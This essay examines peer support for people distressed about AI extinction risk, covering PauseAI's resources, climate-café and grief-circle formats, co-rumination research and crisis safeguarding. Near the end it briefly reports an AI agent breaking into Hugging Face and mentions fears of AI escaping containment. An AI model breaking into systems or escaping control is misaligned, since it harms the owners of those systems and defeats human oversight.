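Lack of money explains part of the gap. In mid-2026, PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 in three years and expected to run out of money in October, according to *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, which Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, wrote with da Rui. About 200 people a month were applying to volunteer, and newcomers across the organisation were arriving faster than it could take them in. PauseAI needed $300,000 a year to survive, or $125 for each of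 its roughly 2,400 annual applicants, which is about the price of one session with a therapist on Scammell's 2023 list.

Even so, more money would not necessarily go to wellbeing. The new posts that Da Rui and Fournes would create with $1 million or $3.5 million a year are in organising, policy, fundraising, operations, public affairs and content. They may expect local organisers to look after people as part of the job. Grassroots groups in general have been very underfunded compared with the rest of AI safety, as Gates (2026) argued in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, and a group that might close in four months will probably hire a fundraiser before a counsellor.

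### PauseAI's page on psychology

A volunteer who searches PauseAI's website for help with fear will find *The difficult psychology of existential risk*. Most of it explains why the public finds existential risk hard to bring up, believe, understand and act on, so that campaigners can be more convincing and empathetic.

Several of the explanations are about disbelief. People expect life to go on as normal even during a disaster. They reject ideas that contradict their existing beliefs, such as the belief that somebody competent is in charge. Everyone who has predicted the end of the world has been wrong, and nobody likes to think about their own death. The author asks campaigners to be patient with people in denial, who are neither stupid nor doing it on purpose.

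This could help a volunteer whose family laughed at them, since ridicule hurts less when it looks like an ordinary reaction to bad news. But the page barely allows for people who have studied the arguments and disagree. A volunteer who takes it literally might start to think every sceptical friend is in denial, and would then have fewer people to talk to. PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, has shown that he is aware of this kind of bias. *Psychology of AI doomers and AI optimists*, which he wrote with Ivanov, discusses both camps and warns readers that the two of them are "AI doomers", which affected what they noticed.

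The page has two short passages for readers who are already frightened. In the first, the author admits to feeling stressed and anxious while writing, partly from fear of the end of the world and partly from pressure to do something about it, and says this stress can motivate people or paralyse them. In the second, about hopelessness, the author makes a comparison to a cancer diagnosis, as the undenial club's organiser did. But instead of inviting readers to talk about the news, the author tells them they can help by writing a letter, going to a protest, donating or joining a community, and ends by asking them to join PauseAI.

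That may be good advice for someone who feels hopeless because they have nothing to do, but it is poor advice for someone who can't get out of bed, and the page doesn't mention doctors, therapists or crisis lines. Other parts could make an anxious reader feel worse. The author thinks people should react to extinction risks more as they would to an adrenaline-filled emergency, and suggests telling listeners who aren't upset by the end of the world that everyone they care about will die. That might be useful to a campaigner, but it won't help a reader who already lies awake thinking about extinction.

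### The long war

Holly Elmore, the founder and executive director of PauseAI US (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*), disagrees with the idea that people should live in a state of emergency. In a post on the EA Forum, she argued that many people try to keep the urgency of the danger in mind at all times, as though refusing to live normally were a way of fighting it. She considers this a delusion that wears people out and has no effect on AI companies.

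Elmore also thinks panic spreads, because when someone begins to relax, allies who mistake panic for seriousness pull them back in. Some people tell themselves they only have to keep going for three years, after which they will have either won or died. She warns that this can lead burnt-out people to see an upside to dying. Anyone who reaches that point needs a crisis line or a doctor, whatever they believe about AI.

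Instead, she proposes creating places, including PauseAI US, where people "support each other for the long war". Members would do their part, enjoy what is good in life and accept that if the world ends, it won't be their fault. She rejects heroic responsibility by name, as one commenter on the 2023 compilation did.

A reader asked whether this meant giving up on the possibility that AI becomes catastrophic very soon. Elmore questioned whether the people who say they are preparing for that are really working, or just panicking and talking themselves out of anything that takes time. She thought that if nothing useful could be done within three years, people should do things that take longer. Her reply is reasonable as strategy, but it may not comfort someone who expects to die before the longer plan succeeds.

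In Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*, published in October 2026, PauseAI volunteer Laiba Rehman said she thought AI could cause human extinction within two years. She had put her astrophysics degree on hold and given up, for now, on becoming a professor. She told the magazine that she cries about it "a few times a week" because she loves everyone and doesn't want the world to end. Crying over that belief is not a disorder, but a friend who took Elmore's view might still ask her what she would want to have kept if the world is still here after two years.

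Elmore's post also defends her organisation's strategy. She complains that recruits would rather make a viral video than build up protests over years, so her advice to settle in for the long term suits PauseAI US as well as its members' health, though that doesn't make the advice wrong. She describes the kind of place she wants to create rather than a programme, and the post lists no meeting or contact for a volunteer who is struggling now.

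A long-time volunteer with both organisations gives newcomers more practical advice. It starts with normal mental-health advice, which the volunteer says still applies because nobody can emotionally grasp the end of the world anyway, and the usual tools for anxiety and grief still work. The volunteer advises people to listen to professionals and to those who love them, and then to take action, which the volunteer calls the antidote to anxiety. Anyone in an acute crisis, or working in a way they can't keep up, is told to make getting well their first priority while others carry on with the campaign. This is better guidance for a frightened person than PauseAI's own page, mainly because it starts with normal mental-health advice.

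### Company in local groups

The same volunteer's story shows how hard it is to separate the effect of being with other people from the effect of taking action. Over about a year from March 2023, the volunteer grew more and more anxious about extinction while donating and helping online. After breaking down sobbing in the shower one evening, the volunteer decided to start a PauseAI group in Phoenix, Arizona, with nobody else in the state to help. The volunteer, who had social anxiety, began by handing out flyers and expected mockery, but almost everyone was nice.

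Today the volunteer feels anxious when taking action and depressed when not, so the recovery is limited. The anxiety is now about things like giving presentations rather than the end of the world, although the volunteer still thinks it more likely than not that everyone will die soon. The volunteer credits action and "a lot of processing" for the change. Other members joined only later, so this account provides little evidence about how being with others affects people.

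By July 2025, PauseAI Phoenix was meeting monthly at an ice-cream shop in Scottsdale. It welcomed anyone concerned about AI, promised no strict agenda, and told people they could come late or leave early. Members spend some of the time planning and some chatting, according to a later invitation. The meetings are small. The group's event page lists seven attendees for a separate meeting and action workshop. In a group that size, a newcomer can talk to everyone, and the others will probably notice if a regular stops coming.

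Members have given each other this kind of informal company since the movement began. Will Petillo joined PauseAI about six months after it started, when it was just a Discord server. He recalled on Into AI Safety's *Getting Into PauseAI w/ Will Petillo* that Meindertsma did some of the work and most of the others were "chatting and giving moral support". Petillo mentioned this to show how little was getting done, but a lonely person might have preferred it to a well-run campaign.

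Organisers now value social events and local groups mostly because they keep volunteers involved. PauseAI's British branch held social events throughout 2025, including a party for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and reported in *One year of PauseAI UK* that these events strengthen the sense of community that keeps people active for months and years. Similarly, da Rui and Fournes describe local groups as "a setting where caring about this is ordinary", which both recruits people and keeps them. They cite a study of Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil-rights campaign in 1964, in which applicants who knew other participants were more likely to go through with it. This is evidence that friends keep people in a movement, but not that people feel better there. Some may stay because they would lose their friends if they left.

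Many people said they lacked a place where worrying about AI is ordinary, and larger events can provide one too. A participant in a 2026 conference for campaigners thought the protest there drew limited attention from outsiders but was valuable for building solidarity, according to *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*. People at events like this both have company and take action, so the events can't show which of the two made them feel better.

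Local groups also vary in how much their members have in common. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances about AI. A newcomer who wants to talk about their fear of dying may meet a member who is angry about data centres, and even if they get on well, the newcomer will have to explain that fear again.

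PauseAI has national groups in more than fifteen countries but no organised presence in Asia. A user called equal-aqua asked in *Lack of local communities*, on PauseAI's Discord, how to help without a group nearby. Someone suggested that equal-aqua post their city so that others could find them, and added that Americans should join the separate PauseAI US server.

That separation confuses people. In *Best way to start a local group*, a PauseAI volunteer recounts applying to start a chapter without realising that the application was going to PauseAI US, and having no reply more than a month later. Relations between the two organisations have since broken down. In the second half of 2026, PauseAI publicly withdrew its support for the leaders of PauseAI US, objecting to attacks on people's character. Elmore has said that it is wrong to work for AI companies, so people who do, or whose partners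 do, may feel uncomfortable talking about their fears at PauseAI US.

While waiting, the would-be organiser used an events site to set up a coffee meetup for people worried about existential risk. A meetup like this needs no approval from either organisation, and attendees don't have to hand out flyers, but someone has to keep turning up. Da Rui and Fournes write that local groups sometimes ended when one or two main volunteers got busy or moved away.

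## Sharing and grief circles like those of climate groups

Anyone starting a regular meeting for people frightened about AI can copy the format climate groups use. People distressed about climate change have met in small circles for more than a decade, and organisers have published instructions that an outsider could follow. A few people have since run similar circles about AI. Most of the evidence for the climate circles comes from participants' own accounts, and there seem to be no studies of the AI circles.

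### The climate café listening circle

Climate cafés borrow from death cafés, which began in the UK as places to talk openly about dying over tea. The first climate café was probably in Birnam and Dunkeld, Scotland, in 2015, according to The Optimist Daily (2021). Taking turns to speak while others listen is a much older custom. Spellman reports in *How Cafes are Creating Space to Talk About the Planet* that people involved in Canadian cafés cite the talking circles of many Indigenous cultures as an earlier example.

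Rebecca Nestor and Gillian Broad developed the version called the listening circle. Climate Psychology Alliance's *A space to speak freely about your feelings around the climate crisis* explains what happens at one:

1. A person books a free place, usually online. Anyone aged 18 or over can come.
2. Two trained facilitators welcome up to ten people and explain the format. Everyone agrees to keep what they hear confidential.
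3. People say how the climate crisis makes them feel, generally in two rounds. They can also just listen.
4. The circle ends after about 90 minutes. Nobody has to do anything afterwards, and people can book again.

With ten people and two rounds, each turn lasts about four minutes.

The rules mostly exclude things that happen at other climate meetings. There is no guest speaker, so nobody is there as the expert, and the conversation stays on feelings instead of science or policy. Nobody gives advice, so people can describe a feeling without having to defend it or listen to a solution. There is also no call to act, and Nestor told The Optimist Daily that people are under no pressure to join a group or change their minds about anything. She thought people avoid the subject because it hurts, and that they need to imagine a changed climate in some detail before they can think about it clearly.

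Not every climate café works this way. Some promote climate action, so a person who wants a rest from campaigning should check before going.

### The climate circle

Climate and Mind's *Climate Circle* describes a format that facilitators began using in Seattle in January 2020. The circle was free, met one Monday evening a month, and let up to 16 people drop in. It gives each person ten minutes, which is more suitable than four for someone who has told nobody about their fear.

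The two-hour meeting opens with a bell, five minutes of meditation and short introductions. People then split into groups of three. One person speaks for ten minutes while the other two listen in silence, and they swap until all three have spoken. They then spend five minutes talking about what it was like to speak and to listen. Afterwards everyone reconvenes for an open discussion.

Listeners are supposed to stay neutral and not even nod, because a speaker who sees a reaction may start trying to manage it. Speakers try to discuss the details of world events only where those details affect them, so that they don't spend their ten minutes reporting the news. In the final five minutes, listeners avoid reassuring the speaker or questioning whether a feeling is justified.

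That last rule might have helped the web writer on the EA Forum, though it may seem unkind. Many people who replied to her offered reassurance or argued about her numbers, which didn't give her much chance to say more. The climate circle is also stricter than Filmer's case clinics, where members can give advice at the end.

Facilitators can help people who don't know where to start by asking, for example, what they feel when they think about the future or what they love about being alive. Amnesty International Canada's *Guidelines for a Climate Circle*, which copies the format, warns that the exercise is meant to give people a safe place to share strong emotions, and not necessarily to make them feel better.

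### The Work That Reconnects

Joanna Macy, an American environmentalist and scholar of Buddhism, designed a longer workshop that does end in action. Her colleagues explain it on Mind & Life Podcast's *Systems Change* (2026). After visiting a symposium about the work of the ocean explorer Jacques Cousteau, Macy spent about a year in despair. Later, while leading a workshop for academics, she set aside her script and asked people how they really felt about the world. She called the resulting method "despair work" and much later renamed it the Work That Reconnects.

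A workshop can last two hours or a whole weekend. After agreeing on confidentiality, the group goes through four stages in a fixed order:

1. **Gratitude.** People complete sentences about what they are grateful for, or take turns telling a partner. This is meant to steady them before the harder part.
2. **Honouring pain.** They express fear, grief, anger or numbness through group exercises, in pairs or in a journal. Many people cry. The idea is to stop spending effort on keeping these feelings out.
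3. **Seeing with new eyes.** The facilitator guides them through an exercise in imagination, such as looking at the world as a hawk. They are meant to come to see their pain as a sign of their connection with other living things.
4. **Going forth.** Each person decides on something to do, however small, and tells the group.

Chris Johnstone, who wrote the book *Active Hope* with Macy, explained the order using three reasons people give him for not looking at a global danger: they find it too painful, they think they can't do anything about it, or they feel it has nothing to do with them. Gratitude makes the pain easier to approach, the third stage works against detachment, and choosing an action works against powerlessness.

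The emphasis on grief doesn't suit every setting. Phoebe Tickell, whom Macy mentored, tried the workshops with people in local councils and companies and found that they didn't have the effect she wanted. She replaced much of the grief work with exercises in imagining different futures and making decisions from other points of view. Exercises designed for activists might also work poorly for staff at an AI company.

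### The Good Grief Network

The Good Grief Network's programme is closer to a course. LaUra Schmidt and Aimee Lewis Reau created it as ten steps, one for each weekly meeting. The network's *10 Steps to Resilience & Empowerment in a Chaotic Climate for Everyone* advertised an online group for March to May 2026, so the programme was still running this year.

Each group has at most 15 people, including two trained facilitators. The first meeting lasts two and a half hours, and the rest last two. Members read about a step beforehand, then take turns speaking and listening, without discussion or advice. The standard price was $275, with a lower rate of $175, a higher rate of $375, and scholarships. The network gives no refunds, even to people who get the time zone wrong. The standard price works out to about $13 an hour, far less than a session with a therapist on the 2023 compilation's list.

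An early manual from the Good Grief Network (2018) calls for meetings of at least an hour and a half so that every member gets to speak. Every meeting begins with a check-in and ends with a check-out. Facilitators don't have to be mental-health experts. The creators said they weren't experts themselves, and warned that some members might also need a therapist.

The order of the steps matters too. In Good Grief Network's *10 Steps To Personal Resilience in a Chaotic Climate* (2018), the first step is to accept the problem and its severity. Members are told not to look away from what they glimpse, and to let grief move through them. Later steps cover uncertainty, mortality, gratitude and rest, and the last is to put effort into something meaningful. A drop-in circle doesn't require a ten-week commitment, but meeting with the same people for that long gives members time to build trust, and someone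 will probably notice if one of them is getting worse.

### Evidence from climate groups

The most detailed study, *Feeling your emotions is an act of rebellion* (Cooper, 2024), is based on only 17 interviews. Madison Cooper, then a master's student at the University of Alberta, interviewed seven people aged 18 to 24 who had attended climate cafés in Canada and ten people who ran them. The interviews took place over video between May 2022 and May 2023 and each lasted an hour to an hour and a half. Cooper read the transcripts repeatedly and sorted what people said into themes. A version of the study later appeared in the journal *Social Science & Medicine*.

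The young people said that in a café they no longer felt they were burdening friends and family, because everyone had come to listen. One contrasted it with speaking at city hall, where an activist tells a polished story that has to have a purpose. In a café, the same person could admit doubting that things would get better. Campaigners against AI also have to sound hopeful in public, and may have few places where they don't have to.

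Participants valued the ban on action mainly because it relieved their guilt, since for an hour or so nobody expected anything of them. Several believed they were not doing enough or were not good enough, and one had felt guilty about going to bed early. Respondents to Greenberg's survey described much the same guilt.

One facilitator rejected the saying that action is the antidote to despair, because she thought people who plant a tree or write a letter still have to deal with their despair. The long-time PauseAI volunteer who started a group in Phoenix believes nearly the opposite, and credits action for much of the improvement. Both could be right about themselves. Handing out flyers may help someone who has done nothing so far, but a person who has campaigned every evening for a year may need rest.

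The young people also mentioned drawbacks. A climate café after a full day of classes was one more climate event to attend. One person found it healing but was so tired they wanted to go home. Some feared they would be unable to stop grieving once they began. A facilitator without clinical training worried that emotions would become too strong for her to handle, but a psychiatrist she asked said this was very rare. Other facilitators stressed that they needed professional services to refer people to.

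Cooper writes that attending a café increased hope and resilience, but the study measured neither. It had no questionnaires, no scores from before the café and no comparison group. Ten of the 17 interviewees ran cafés and so had reason to believe in them. The interviewees also knew that Cooper had attended and facilitated cafés herself. She acknowledges that people with good experiences were more likely to volunteer, so the study probably missed people who went once, hated it and never returned.

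All 17 were also involved in climate activism. Their experience is therefore a better guide to what a circle might do for an exhausted PauseAI volunteer or AI safety researcher than to what it might do for a member of the public who has just read a frightening article.

Two reviews looked for more evidence and found little. *Climate cafés as a space for navigating climate emotions* (De Jong, Harris and colleagues, 2025) searched four academic databases for work published from 2015 to 2024 and found no academic study that met its criteria. It did find 41 documents from outside the academic literature, in which participants reported feeling less isolated, less anxious and more hopeful. Cafés had no standard way to evaluate themselves, and some had trouble including people from marginalised communities.

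The other review, *Nature‐Based and Community‐Level Responses to Climate Distress in Young People* (Bhupati, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), screened 5,828 records and kept 11. Ten of these were qualitative, including Cooper's study and feedback on a Good Grief Network programme for teenagers, which gave no information about who the teenagers were. The only study that used validated scales was about a university course with 190 students, not a sharing circle. The reviewers call the evidence preliminary but promising.

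Bhupati and colleagues also class the Canadian cafés as an "action-based" programme, alongside projects in which students restored abandoned land. They recommend that future programmes connect emotional reflection with action. Cooper's interviewees valued the cafés largely because nobody asked them to act, so an organiser who followed the review's advice could remove what they liked best.

Macy's workshops have reached far more people than these studies cover, but it is hard to say how many because nobody has to register to run one. The Work That Reconnects Network has about 200 facilitator members. Johnstone told the Mind & Life Podcast that in the early 1990s he began to doubt whether his own workshops did any good. He surveyed participants a year after they attended, and thirty-something replied. Most described the workshop as life-changing in some way. This follow-up was much longer than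 the 12 weeks in the CBT Lab's published results, but too few people replied to tell much, and a workshop can change someone's life without improving their mental health.

More recently, over 12,000 people have taken part in a seven-week online course based on *Active Hope*. Of the roughly 400 who finished it and answered a survey, more than 90% reported being significantly more motivated to make a difference and more convinced that they could. These respondents were only about one in 30 of those who started, and people who found the course upsetting or useless had probably left before the survey.

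Research on bereavement suggests caution about how much these circles can ease grief. *A protocol for a pilot randomised controlled trial*, which describes a planned test of an online group for people who have lost someone to cancer, cites earlier findings that peer-led online groups offering only support and connection are not enough to improve grief. Newer programmes try to change habits that prolong grief, such as going over the same thoughts and avoiding reminders. A person can feel less lonely or low and still grieve as much as before, so these findings are compatible with the meta-analysis in which online peer support improved mental health. Mourning a spouse differs from dreading a hotter planet, but a circle that promises to heal grief is still claiming more than the evidence supports.

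### Circles for feelings about AI

The AI Feelings Circle is the AI meeting most like a climate café. It is free, lasts an hour and takes place online every second Saturday. Linda Petrini, who spent seven years in AI research and development, including four at Google Brain, announced the first one for 28 December 2024. She planned for people to take three-minute turns speaking from their own experience, using "I", with no debate or advice.

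In the later format, a moderator keeps time through two rounds, and nobody interrupts. Some sessions have a theme. People can use an alias, stay silent, arrive late or leave early, and sessions are not recorded. Usually three to nine people have attended. At three minutes a turn, nine people would need 54 minutes for both rounds, so a much larger group would need shorter turns or have to split in two. Petrini wanted the format to be easy to copy so that others could start their own circles.

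The AI Feelings Circle welcomes all views on AI, including enthusiasm. Participants can talk about losing their job, AI art, or the end of the world. This makes it easy to attend without having decided how dangerous AI is, but someone who fears extinction may be the only person on the call who does. The others won't argue or laugh, though they may not know what the person is talking about, and the format leaves no time to explain.

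Petrini had mixed reasons for starting it. *Feeling with and about AI* (Petrini, 2024) describes grief about the possible loss of humanity to AI, but much of the essay is about feeling seen by the chatbot Claude and coming to love it. She wanted to meet others who had had such experiences. A frightened newcomer might be surprised to hear another member speak warmly about the technology they dread, though some may find that more interesting than meeting only people who agree with them.

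Other circles have been shorter-lived or less focused on fear. Thaumazo's *AI & Us* was a series of seven online conversations, based in Montreal, that emphasized deep listening and was open to artists, technologists and anyone curious. 9Zero's *AI, Oh My!* was a lightly facilitated sharing circle over lunch in Seattle, at a hub for people who work on climate solutions. It defined "AI anxiety" broadly enough to include worries about jobs, start-ups and investors. *Let's Talk How AI Makes Us Feel*, a small online event that vidhya advertised to people with mixed feelings, combined talking with practical guidance on using AI safely.

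Few of these organisers name a climate group as their model. The clearest case of borrowing came before most people were worried about AI. In *Artificial Intelligence / Real Feelings*, Beer (2021) told visitors to the Mozilla Festival, an event about the internet and society, that her workshop drew on the Work That Reconnects. She had run it with groups of two to 25 people. She wanted people to bring emotion and intuition into their work on technology, and did not mention catastrophe.

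The AI Feelings Circle has timed turns, silent listeners and a ban on debate, as a climate café might, but Petrini doesn't credit climate cafés for the format. Talking circles are old and widespread, so she could have learned it in many places. The Seattle lunch was held at a climate venue, but its format wasn't described as coming from climate groups. The undenial club, whose organiser also ruled out debate, described itself as peer support and did not mention climate groups.

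### Meetings for discussion

Some gatherings are called "circles" or "cafés" but are for discussing AI. A worried person can find good company there, though participants are free to disagree with one another.

The Kāpiti AI Circle, on the coast north of Wellington in New Zealand, is one of these. Globaia's *Kāpiti AI Circle* lists nine topics for members to discuss in rotation, including work, children, democracy and the energy that AI uses. The circle promises plain language and asks people to be curious before they are certain. Its members also aim to be honest about the risks without "surrendering to despair". That is a sensible rule for a public discussion, but it might make someone already in despair feel unwelcome. Local people also meet to discuss AI at the AI Café in Auburn, Alabama.

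Marketplace's *At this San Francisco picnic, people share their AI anxieties* (2026) describes a gathering to talk about slowing AI down, which looked like a sharing circle from a distance. A couple of dozen people came over a Sunday afternoon to a park between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI, and some sat in a ring on a large blanket. When one woman said she agreed that safety was an engineering problem, a protest organiser strongly disagreed. He expected a superhuman AI to break out once, after which it would be "game over".

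At the picnic that expectation was a claim for others to answer, whereas in a listening circle he could have said how it felt without anyone having to judge whether it was true. Dony Christie, who organised the picnic, hoped that people from rival companies might talk to each other there, and he wanted to help people towards a skilful kind of fear. The picnic may have been as welcome as a support group to someone whose friends won't discuss AI at all, but someone trying to stop searching for forecasts would have heard several more there.

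The 2025 Sensemaking Summer School was a residential week for researchers and others interested in existential risk who felt that things were not going well. It covered how societies learn to cooperate and what its organisers called the "inner dimension". The programme offered frameworks and practical tools but did not mention sharing grief, so it was more like a course than a sharing or grief circle.

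Most of these meetings are over, or show no recent sign of life:

| Meeting | Main purpose | Link to climate groups | Latest known activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Feelings Circle | Sharing feelings | Similar rules | October 2025 |
| AI, Oh My! | Sharing feelings, learning skills | Climate venue | Undated |
| Let's Talk How AI Makes Us Feel | Feelings and guidance | None stated | Over, nine attended |
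| AI & Us | Reflective conversation | None stated | Ended August 2023 |
| Beer's workshop | Bringing feelings into tech work | Draws on the Work That Reconnects | March 2021 |
| Kāpiti AI Circle | Discussion | None stated | First meeting "soon" in July 2026 |
| San Francisco picnic | Discussion | None stated | Autumn 2026 |
| Sensemaking Summer School | Course | None stated | September 2025 |

Anyone looking for a circle about AI risk this month may want to write to the organiser before making plans. Climate circles are easier to find, but those run by the Climate Psychology Alliance are for people affected by the climate and ecological crisis, so someone worried only about AI would be out of place. The Good Grief Network invites painful feelings about the state of the world in general, so AI is more likely to fit, but anyone considering paying for its ten weeks may want to ask first.

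### Whether grief suits a forecast

Climate groups can mourn losses that have already happened. *Claiming ecological grief* describes funerals held for melting glaciers in Iceland, Switzerland and Mexico, and ordinary funerals are known to help people take in a loss and find comfort together. People worried about AI have no such loss to mourn, because the catastrophe they fear is a forecast, and informed people disagree about it. The EA Forum post *knowing too much alone*, which compares worry about AI with climate anxiety, says that recent security incidents don't prove every strong claim about the risk.

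People also grieve over climate losses that have not happened yet, which makes the contrast less sharp. *Eco-Anxiety*, a review of research on climate emotions, found that people were sad about both changes that had already occurred and losses they anticipated. Cooper's interviewees felt a sense of loss about their own futures. The opening text of a Good Grief Network manual includes the phrase "the loss of our imagined future". Psychologists call grief that starts before a loss anticipatory grief, and relatives of a dying person often feel it.

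People can lose a future they imagined even if the event they fear never comes. Laiba Rehman, the PauseAI volunteer who put her astrophysics degree on hold, would still have lost time on the degree if AI development stopped tomorrow. A group could help her mourn that without anyone having to decide whether humanity will survive.

Petrini's account is the best first-hand evidence that grieving about AI can help. Guilt and panic had driven her early work on AI safety, and her attempts to contribute kept failing. Around 2022 she let herself grieve the possible loss of humanity. After that, she wrote, she could step back from the constant news and concentrate on healing. But the grief returned, and more often as she came to expect advanced AI sooner. Each big announcement made her mourn the version of herself who thought there was more time. She felt that every wave of grief brought more clarity.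 Another person might just have felt worse every few weeks, and we can't tell from one account which response is more common.

Macy's early workshops are the nearest precedent. Activists in Europe made thousands of photocopies of her pamphlet while the United States was stationing nuclear missiles in Germany. They feared a war that might kill almost everyone, and that war has not come. Their grief was still reasonable, because the missiles were a real danger. The workshops benefited anyone who left better able to campaign or sleep, but people who left certain that the world was finished, and planned their lives accordingly, made a serious mistake.

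The main case against grief circles for AI is that grieving usually involves accepting a loss, and acceptance is the wrong response to a question that is still open. The Good Grief Network's first step asks members to accept how severe the problem is. For climate change, members can check much of this against measurements, such as average global temperatures reaching about 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels over a 12-month period. People worried about AI have only forecasts, which disagree. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but unlikely may need help living with uncertainty more than help mourning.

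A rule against debate stops people in a climate café from arguing about policy. In an AI group, the same rule could make the problem worse, as in the undenial club, by making it awkward to question the forecast. Talking repeatedly about bad feelings can also make people more anxious, whatever the subject.

Climate groups have had to revise their premises. Johnstone and Macy rewrote *Active Hope* ten years after its first edition because they no longer thought its tone fitted a world that had got so much worse. Forecasts about AI may need revising much more often, toward either more or less danger. If a circle built its meetings around a catastrophe predicted for 2027 and it didn't happen, the circle would need a way to tell its members in 2028 that they could stop grieving.

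The listening circle avoids most of this because it doesn't ask people to believe anything. A member can be terrified one week and doubtful the next without breaking a rule. So an AI group would do better to copy the climate café's silence and timed turns than the Good Grief Network's first step. The climate circle's questions need only a little editing. "How do you experience grief as it relates to climate change?" assumes that the person is grieving, as would the same question about AI, but "What feelings come up, when you think about the future?" could be used unchanged.

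## What can go wrong in peer groups, and how groups guard against it

A well-meant peer group could leave its members worse off through co-rumination, which is repeated joint talk about problems and bad feelings. Such talk can bring people closer but also make them more anxious. A group can also mishandle a crisis, fail to notice that a member is getting worse, leak what people tell it, or wear out its volunteers.

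### Shared fear can grow

Talking to friends about a problem usually helps. *Identifying Problem-Talk and Co-rumination in Adolescents’ Social Networks* lists several things friends can offer, including validation, advice and the knowledge that one isn't alone. The talk becomes co-rumination when friends keep returning to the same problem and dwell on how bad it feels.

Most of the research is about children and teenagers. University of Missouri researchers found that girls who co-ruminated more went on to have closer friendships but also more symptoms of depression and anxiety, according to Youth Today's *Prospective Associations of Co-Rumination With Friendship and Emotional Adjustment* (2007). The closer friendships then led to more co-rumination. Boys' friendships also became closer, but their symptoms did not increase. In *Clarifying co-rumination*, which followed 83 girls in early adolescence,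 those who co-ruminated more had more depressive symptoms, but co-rumination did not predict how the symptoms would change. A study of this size could easily miss a small effect.

Adults show a milder version of the same trade-off. In *Investigating links between co-rumination and personality, social functioning, and emotional well-being*, Denson, Moulds and Grisham (2026) surveyed 495 UK adults aged 18 to 87. Each rated 27 statements about how they talk with one person they confide in. People who co-ruminated more were less lonely and happier with their relationships, but more anxious. They were no more depressed or stressed, and most of the associations were small. Everyone answered only once, so co-rumination may not cause the anxiety; anxious people may talk about their problems more.

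None of these studies looked at AI risk groups. Denson and colleagues mention climate activist groups among the settings researchers have overlooked. The effect could be weaker or stronger in a facilitated call with six people than between two friends talking in a bedroom. It may be stronger for members who are already struggling, since *Co-Rumination with Peers Predicts Risk for Depression* cites evidence that co-rumination makes existing vulnerabilities worse in teenagers.

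Research suggests that facilitators can watch for people sharing unpleasant feelings passively and repeatedly. This makes their problems look larger and seem unsolvable, according to *Effectiveness of a blended school-based mindfulness program for the prevention of co-rumination*. Mood suffers most when nobody tries to find a distraction or solve the problem.

Timed turns give partial protection. In a listening circle nobody can reply, so members can't encourage each other to dwell on their fears. But the rule also prevents problem solving, and someone who describes the same dread every fortnight for a year is still dwelling on it. Filmer's case clinics end with advice and the CBT Lab sets exercises, so both go beyond describing the problem.

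Facilitators can also ask about specific events. When people ruminate alone, abstract questions such as "Why do I feel like this?" do more harm than concrete ones such as "What happened?" Denson and colleagues knew of no study that had tested this for people ruminating together, but asking a member what happened this week is easy. Members could also rate their anxiety before and after each meeting for a month or two. If their anxiety keeps going up, the group should change what it does.

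Members of an AI group can also raise one another's estimates of the danger. The risk is probably greater in a group that assumes the danger is real, as the undenial club did, than in one that welcomes every view, as the AI Feelings Circle does, though nobody has compared the two. Someone who made up their mind years ago risks little among people who agree, and may find their company a relief, but someone who read a frightening article last week would be safer in a group with mixed views.

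### The objection that the fear is misplaced

Some critics, including the linguist Emily M. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con*, think people worried about an AI catastrophe have been misled and need better information. In September, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) recommended books, articles and podcasts for "the anxious and perplexed" in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, because friends, neighbours and relatives had been asking them for reassurance.

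Some critics consider the evidence for the feared scenarios weak or nonexistent. They think that people who predict doom and people who promise a wonderful future both believe powerful, autonomous AI is inevitable, and that this belief benefits big technology companies. If these critics are right, a support group that treats the fear as reasonable may prolong it.

Their list could help some people, such as the web writer on the EA Forum, who might have stopped searching for estimates after reading a confident case against the whole idea. But "nonexistent" is too strong. One article on the list disputes that OpenAI's models "escaped containment", but the agent that broke into Hugging Face in July had done so. The break-in doesn't show that AI will kill everyone, but someone who knows about it will probably find flat reassurance as unhelpful as a therapist's blank look.

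A group can help people without deciding who is right about the level of risk. Someone who sleeps four hours a night and has stopped seeing friends needs help with both, whether the chance of catastrophe is 50% or close to zero. The critics' objection is still a good reason for groups to tell newcomers that informed people disagree, and to let members change their minds without accusing them of denial.

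### When a member is in crisis

A volunteer can listen, stay with the person and help them reach someone qualified. A volunteer can also safely ask the person directly whether they are thinking about suicide, because the question does not put the idea in their head. But a volunteer can't judge how great the risk is, and should never promise to keep suicidal thoughts secret.

The volunteer should call emergency services if someone has hurt themselves, intends to do so soon or is threatening somebody else. Someone who has suicidal thoughts but is in no immediate danger should talk to a crisis line or a doctor the same day. So should someone who is losing touch with reality or can no longer eat, sleep or look after themselves. In the United States, people can call or text 988 at any hour. In the UK and Ireland, Samaritans answers calls on 116 123. These services are for anyone in despair, whatever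 the reason, and callers don't have to explain AI first.

Groups that talk about extinction can miss signs that a member is suicidal. If a member says there is no point in planning for next year, the others may take it as a remark about AI timelines when the person means that they don't expect, or want, to be alive. The facilitator should ask which the person means.

The facilitator of an online group can't send an ambulance to someone who is using an alias, as the AI Feelings Circle allows, and could be in any of thirty countries. One solution is for members to give the facilitator, and nobody else, their location and an emergency contact before the first session.

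### PauseAI's safeguarding protocol

PauseAI's safeguarding protocol is the most detailed written procedure in the pause movement. It covers the group's events, Discord server and other online spaces, and creates a Designated Safeguarding Contact, a named person who receives every concern. The contact or a deputy must attend any event longer than a day, and moderators are supposed to pin the contact's username where everyone on Discord can see it. The alternative for concerns about the contact or a senior leader is an outside adviser, whose name the protocol lists as "to be confirmed".

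The listed warning signs include distress, fear and sudden changes in behaviour. Members don't have to be certain before they report something. If anyone is in danger, they call emergency services first, then the safeguarding contact.

A disclosure is when someone tells a volunteer that they have been harmed or are at risk. The protocol tells leaders of local groups what to do:

1. Stop running the event and listen. Use open questions such as "Then what happened?" and avoid leading ones.
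2. Explain the limits of confidentiality. The protocol supplies wording to carry on a card, which includes "I'll keep this as private as I can".
3. Ask what the person would like to happen, and get their contact details.
4. Write a summary, ideally within an hour, send it to the safeguarding contact and delete any other copies.
5. Update the person within a week on anything promised.

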